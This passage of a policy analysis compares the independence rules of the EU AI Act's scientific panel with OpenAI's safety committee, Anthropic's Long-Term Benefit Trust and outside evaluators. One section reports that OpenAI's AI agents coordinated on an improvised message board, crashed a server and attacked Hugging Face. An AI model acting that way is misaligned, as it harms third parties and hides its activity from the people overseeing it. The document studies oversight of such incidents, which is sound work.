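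Tucker and colleagues also raised a problem that stricter recruitment would not solve. The UN report warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own models, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The EU panel could easily do the same, because even a member with no industry ties has to use a lab's figures if nobody else has tested the model. The panel has a better remedy than its UN counterpart, because the AI Office can demand documents from providers and arrange independent evaluations.

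Another of their complaints applies less to the EU. They found that the UN report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and that readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected the importance of the risks or the choice of experts. The EU panel's first topics closely match the European Commission's own examples of systemic risks under the AI Act, so panel members probably had less influence over the agenda. Members may have more influence in future, since the Commission invited them in November to propose topics.

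The critics also had interests to declare. The Tech Policy Press article disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that Tech Policy Press had received money from the Omidyar Network. Even the people best placed to judge an AI panel's independence often have some connection to the bodies or funders involved, which supports part of Zenner's argument.

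Tucker and colleagues compared three ways to handle such connections. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of individual forms, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommended full publication for the UN.

Confidential review might attract experts who would rather not make their relatives' employers public. But the public would then have to trust the reviewers, who in the EU would be the same AI Office staff who work with the panel. If the Commission struggled to fill seats, it could keep relatives' names and employers confidential while publishing the experts' own funding and investments.

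## How the panel's rules compare with those for safety committees inside AI developers

Panel members must be independent of every AI provider. Some developers also call their overseers independent, but a developer safety committee (a board committee, trust or council that oversees the safety of a developer's models) usually has to be independent only of the company's managers or investors. It can hardly be independent of the company itself, because the company set it up and usually pays its members.

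### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to check decisions he was responsible for. The committee's present authority comes from a board resolution of September 2024 and from commitments OpenAI made in October 2025. OpenAI, a nonprofit, was then turning the business it controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the commitments.

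Under the rules for OpenAI's safety committee, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, not to the company. It can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not sit on the company's board. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they get about safety and security.

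Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board. Other members may sit on both boards, and no rule in the commitments prevents Altman from rejoining the committee.

California's memorandum defines an independent director only for the company's board. A majority of that board must be people who are not employees or managers and who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board therefore decides whether its own members are independent. The test doesn't apply to the safety committee's chair, because he may not join that board.

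For safety decisions, the commitments impose a duty instead. Committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. This duty limits the reasons members may act on, whereas the panel's rules limit the ties its experts may have. The duty is broader in one respect, because even a member with no stake in OpenAI may not base a decision on protecting the company's revenue. But it is much harder to enforce, because an outsider can find out whether a member has a contract with OpenAI but not why she approved a model.

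Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The commitments gave OpenAI until late October to designate another. It had meanwhile appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

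According to Fortune (2026), Altman selected the current board himself. The magazine quoted one observer, Fried, who expected these directors to do nothing "crazy" in the near term but warned that less congenial successors might, as happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Although Fried was worried about directors having too much freedom, his argument suggests that the nonprofit's powers are real and that how much it uses them depends largely on who sits on the board.

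### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust") chooses people who run the company and does not review individual models. In its 2023 founding description of the Trust, Anthropic called it an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members that would eventually elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, confirms that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The filing describes the Trust's independence more cautiously, stating that it "is intended to operate as" an independent body.

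Anthropic gave a fuller definition in 2026 when it announced a new trustee, the economist Ben Bernanke. Trustees are independent of the company's management and investors, own no equity in Anthropic, take no share of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. This is stricter on shares than the panel's rules, under which a member may own €40,000 of stock in a lab. But the definition mentions equity only in Anthropic, so a trustee with large holdings in OpenAI would still meet it.

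Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees may request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

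Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to become the company's Chief Global Affairs Officer. The move broke no published rule, but trustees who might later get a senior post at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The EU panel has the same weakness, since a member may join an AI lab the day after leaving.

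A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions in the founding description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also described it as a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted on 7 October that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how any override worked.

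It is also unclear how directly the Trust could stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors can prevent them. The Trust's main power is therefore probably its influence over the board, which is strong but slow to use if a release is a week away.

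The closer counterpart to OpenAI's committee is the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the share filing, named the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, according to loops. Because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules do not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, and the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

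### The EU's code of practice and outside evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, also covers company committees. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, envisages that a board committee, or another suitable independent body such as a council, will oversee how the company manages systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The chapter sets no test of independence for the overseers comparable to the panel's provider bar, so each company largely decides for itself who is independent enough. The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both qualify under the chapter.

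The code sets stricter requirements for the people who test models. Its Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint an appropriately qualified evaluator.

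The AI Office has begun to work out what "independent" means for external evaluators of general-purpose AI models. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. In October it published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. According to the page that introduces the report, evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Office plans to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Participants suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change.

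A score suits this work better than a ban. Providers usually pay the evaluators they hire, so a requirement to be free from financial influence cannot forbid payment. A score can distinguish between a firm that earns 5 percent of its income from one lab and a firm that earns 80 percent. But the Office should be careful not to set the minimum score too high. If hardly any evaluators met it, companies might claim the exemption for when no qualified evaluator is available, and their models would then get no outside test.

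These criteria do not apply to the panel. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) expressly excluded the panel from the workshop, along with the experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act requires those experts to meet the same criteria as panel members.

In March 2026, the Commission drafted more detailed independence criteria for them. The draft criteria covered shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, as well as contracts, over the previous 12 months, whereas the panel's rules have no look-back period. In the Future of Life Institute's response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) objected that officials only had to take these criteria "into account". The draft also did not cover research funding or access to computing and, unlike the panel's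 rules, required no declaration of interests.

### The rules side by side

| | Scientific panel | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | Oversight body under the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of whom | Every AI provider | Stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions; for the chair, also the company's board | Anthropic's management and investors | Left to the company |
| Who appoints | The Commission, after a public call | Presumably the nonprofit's board | The existing trustees, after consulting the company | The company |
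| Who pays | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | The commitments have no rule; presumably OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic, for time and service only | Usually the company |
| Barred ties | Jobs and contracts with providers | For the chair, a seat on the company's board | Equity in Anthropic or a share of its profits | Left to the company |
| What the public can see | CVs, declarations of interests, most opinions | The commitments to the two states | Trustees' names and an outline of the rules | Left to the company |
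| Who can remove a member | The Commission, on set grounds | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Unclear, though terms last only a year | The company |
| What the body sees | Public evidence; for up to three members, documents the AI Office obtains | For the chair, what the company's directors see | What it reasonably requests, with exceptions | Left to the company |
| Can it stop a release? | No, but it can alert the AI Office | Yes | Probably only through its directors | Left to the company |

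The panel has the broadest independence rule and the least power over model releases. OpenAI's committee has the most power, but its commitments prohibit few ties. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls between the two, with a clear rule on financial interests and indirect control.

### Three people and five tests

Suppose three people want to serve on the panel or on a developer's safety committee. The first is a professor with no ties to any lab, the second used to work for a lab and still owns shares in it, and the third works for a firm that labs pay to test their models. For the safety committee, assume that the second and third people have these ties to the lab it oversees.

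| | Professor | Former employee with shares | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Eligible | Possibly eligible, but not for cases about the lab | Possibly eligible, but not for cases about a client |
| OpenAI's committee | Eligible | No stated bar | No stated bar |
| Anthropic's Trust | Eligible | Excluded unless she sells | Unclear |
| Oversight body under the code | Eligible | Up to the company | Up to the company |
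| Outside evaluator hired by a lab | Independent, if also qualified | Doubtful | Depends on her firm's reliance on the lab |

The professor passes every test until she takes a seat on either body. If she joins OpenAI's committee, she becomes a director of the nonprofit that controls a provider. If she joins the Trust, she presumably has a paid arrangement with Anthropic. Either role would almost certainly disqualify her from the panel. A company committee can therefore recruit people who are independent in the panel's sense, but they stop being so when they join. How much this matters depends partly on the fee. A small fee would hardly sway a tenured professor, but one as large as her salary might make her reluctant to lose the seat.

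The results differ most for the former employee. The Commission might appoint her to the panel if she declared the shares and stayed out of cases about the lab.

OpenAI's commitments would not expressly exclude her even if her shares were worth millions. She would have to ignore that money when voting on a release, which would be hard. The California memorandum requires "robust" conflict of interest policies, which might keep her off the committee, but it does not specify what they must contain.

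Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would make a former Anthropic employee sell her shares in the company. But a former OpenAI employee who kept her OpenAI shares could become a trustee under the published definition of "financially disinterested", even though she could profit from holding back Anthropic's models. Anthropic could exclude her by reading the term more broadly. The panel's rules handle this case better because they treat a tie to any provider as relevant.

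The AI Office's wording would be a poor fit for a lab shareholder who wanted to be an outside evaluator. Her shares would give her a stake in the lab's success, but the lab could not use them to pressure her as it could with a contract. A sensible scoring system would still count the shares.

Under Uuk's proposal for evaluators appointed by the Commission, people could join directly from a lab until 2 August 2028, with no restriction based on past ties, because qualified candidates are scarce. They could not have current ties, which presumably include shares. After that date, a conflict arising from a relationship with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, officials would consider only ties to the provider under evaluation.

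This seems a better way to treat her than the panel's rules, which are stricter for current lab employees than for shareholders. Evaluators need the knowledge she gained from her years at the lab, whereas her shares only give her a reason to be lenient.

The bar on contracts with providers covers only the evaluator's own contracts, not her firm's, so the Commission could appoint her to the panel and keep her out of cases about her firm's clients.

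If an employee of a testing firm paid by OpenAI sat on OpenAI's committee, she might have to decide whether her own firm's tests were good enough to justify a release. Finding them inadequate would embarrass her employer and perhaps lose it a client. Vélez and Vince are the nearest real comparison, although their companies are customers of OpenAI. A customer can often change suppliers, but a small testing firm may not survive the loss of its largest client.

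The Trust's definition does not clearly cover her. She has no equity or share of the profits, but part of her salary comes from fees Anthropic pays her employer. If Anthropic's managers can cancel that contract, she is not independent of management in any ordinary sense, and the trustees would do better to choose someone else.

The AI Office designed its evaluator criteria for firms like hers. Whether the firm meets them should depend on how much it needs the lab's money, whether the lab can influence its conclusions, and how freely it can refuse a contract.

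### Early access or distance from the company

The best argument for a company committee is that it could act sooner than the panel. OpenAI's AI agents began using an improvised message board on 12 May 2026, according to Not For Private Gain's account of the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The company disclosed the attack on 21 July. The panel held its special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, 150 days after the first messages. A committee with access to the company's safety information could have intervened months earlier.

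It is not known whether anyone told OpenAI's committee in time. A team noticed the messages in May but did not understand their significance, so the committee may have had nothing to act on. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The case shows what early access could make possible but does not show that the committee used it.

The evidence for the committee's power over releases is better. Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had also delayed models on many other occasions, and he reported no resistance. The EU panel is advisory and cannot delay a release. But a company may willingly wait a few days for more test results and still fight a decision to withhold its best model for a year. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects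 the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

Company committees also work under pressures that the panel does not face. OpenAI's committee is made up of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to oversee the company. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the business, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion. Even directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board therefore serve a charity whose budget depends on OpenAI's success. They have a duty to consider only the mission, but they might sincerely believe that a larger endowment serves it.

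The panel does not face that pressure, and a company has little to offer its members while they serve. Readers can also examine the members' declarations. The panel can compare companies as well: if several labs had similar incidents, it could ask whether they had made the same mistake, while each company's committee would mostly know about its own.

The panel's distance from developers also has disadvantages, however. The panel sees less of a company's internal evidence than a safety committee does and cannot act on its own warnings. The Commission, which pays the panel, may also have political reasons not to confront an American company. Payment by the company need not make committee members lenient. A decent fee gives them time to read test results, whereas panel members are not paid for alerts they draft on their own initiative.

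Unlike most company committees, OpenAI's also has some oversight from public officials. The two attorneys general get advance notice of certain changes, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes over the California memorandum. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". These officials could intervene if the committee became a formality, but only if they learned of it.

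On balance, a safety committee inside the company is better placed than the panel to prevent a dangerous release, though the panel can judge one more honestly when a lot of money is at stake. Neither can replace the other, but the AI Office could help the panel review the committee's work. Its requests to a provider could plausibly cover the minutes of the meeting where the committee approved a model. A panel rapporteur could use those minutes to see what the committee knew, what it asked and whether managers answered.

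### Which panel rules a company could adopt

Published declarations would be the easiest rule for AI developers to adopt. Members of a company's safety committee could fill in the panel's form almost unchanged, with an extra question about what they are paid to serve. Outsiders would then not have to search OpenAI's website to learn that a director's company is one of its customers. Company directors often have more investments than academics do, so their forms should include amounts, which the panel's form omits.

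Some executives might decline a seat on a safety committee rather than publish their holdings, but that would be a modest loss. Sixty panel members accepted publication for a post that pays only for particular tasks, and a company can offer much more.

Companies could also publish the reasoning behind their decisions on independence. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and what standard it uses. The panel's rules would be a poor model for this because the Commission does not have to publish its assessments of members' conflicts.

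Task-by-task recusal would work for only some of the ties that members of a company's safety committee might have. A panel member with shares in one lab can still work on models from unrelated companies, but a company committee examines the same company every time, so a member with a large stake in it would have to step aside from nearly everything. The only real remedies are to sell the stake or leave the committee. Recusal is useful when the tie is to someone other than the company, such as a testing firm whose work the committee is reviewing or a customer that wants early access to a model.

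Recusal also requires enough members. If one of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee stepped aside, the other would decide alone. The company could name substitutes in advance, preferably chosen by the Trust. It should also calculate majorities from the remaining members only, so that recusals don't work like votes against action, as they do on the panel.

A safety committee inside an AI developer could not adopt the panel's ban on ties to AI providers unchanged, because no one would be eligible to serve. A committee member who receives a fee from the company has a contract with it, and a director has duties to it even if she is unpaid.

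A company could adopt a narrower version that bars members from any financial relationship with it except a fixed fee for the seat. The fee should be in cash, and the company should not be able to change it in response to a decision. The Trust's published rule already comes close to this. The company could extend the ban to consultancy, research grants and contracts with a member's employer, which would exclude our evaluator. It could apply the panel's full ban to ties with every other provider, since committee members don't need contracts with competitors.

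A company could restrict the jobs members take after they leave more easily than the Commission could. Uuk proposed a 12-month ban on employment with model providers for evaluators whom the Commission appoints. That ban would cover many possible employers, so some experts would refuse to serve. Anthropic would only have to promise not to hire its own trustees for a year after they leave. It would occasionally lose a good recruit, but trustees could vote against its managers without giving up the chance of an executive post soon afterwards.

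The Commission could apply the Trust's ban on equity to shares in any leading lab, with an exception for ordinary index funds. This would restore part of the rule the Commission dropped from the 2024 draft. Members who could not yet sell their shares would need more time, or would have to stay out of cases about leading labs until they could sell.
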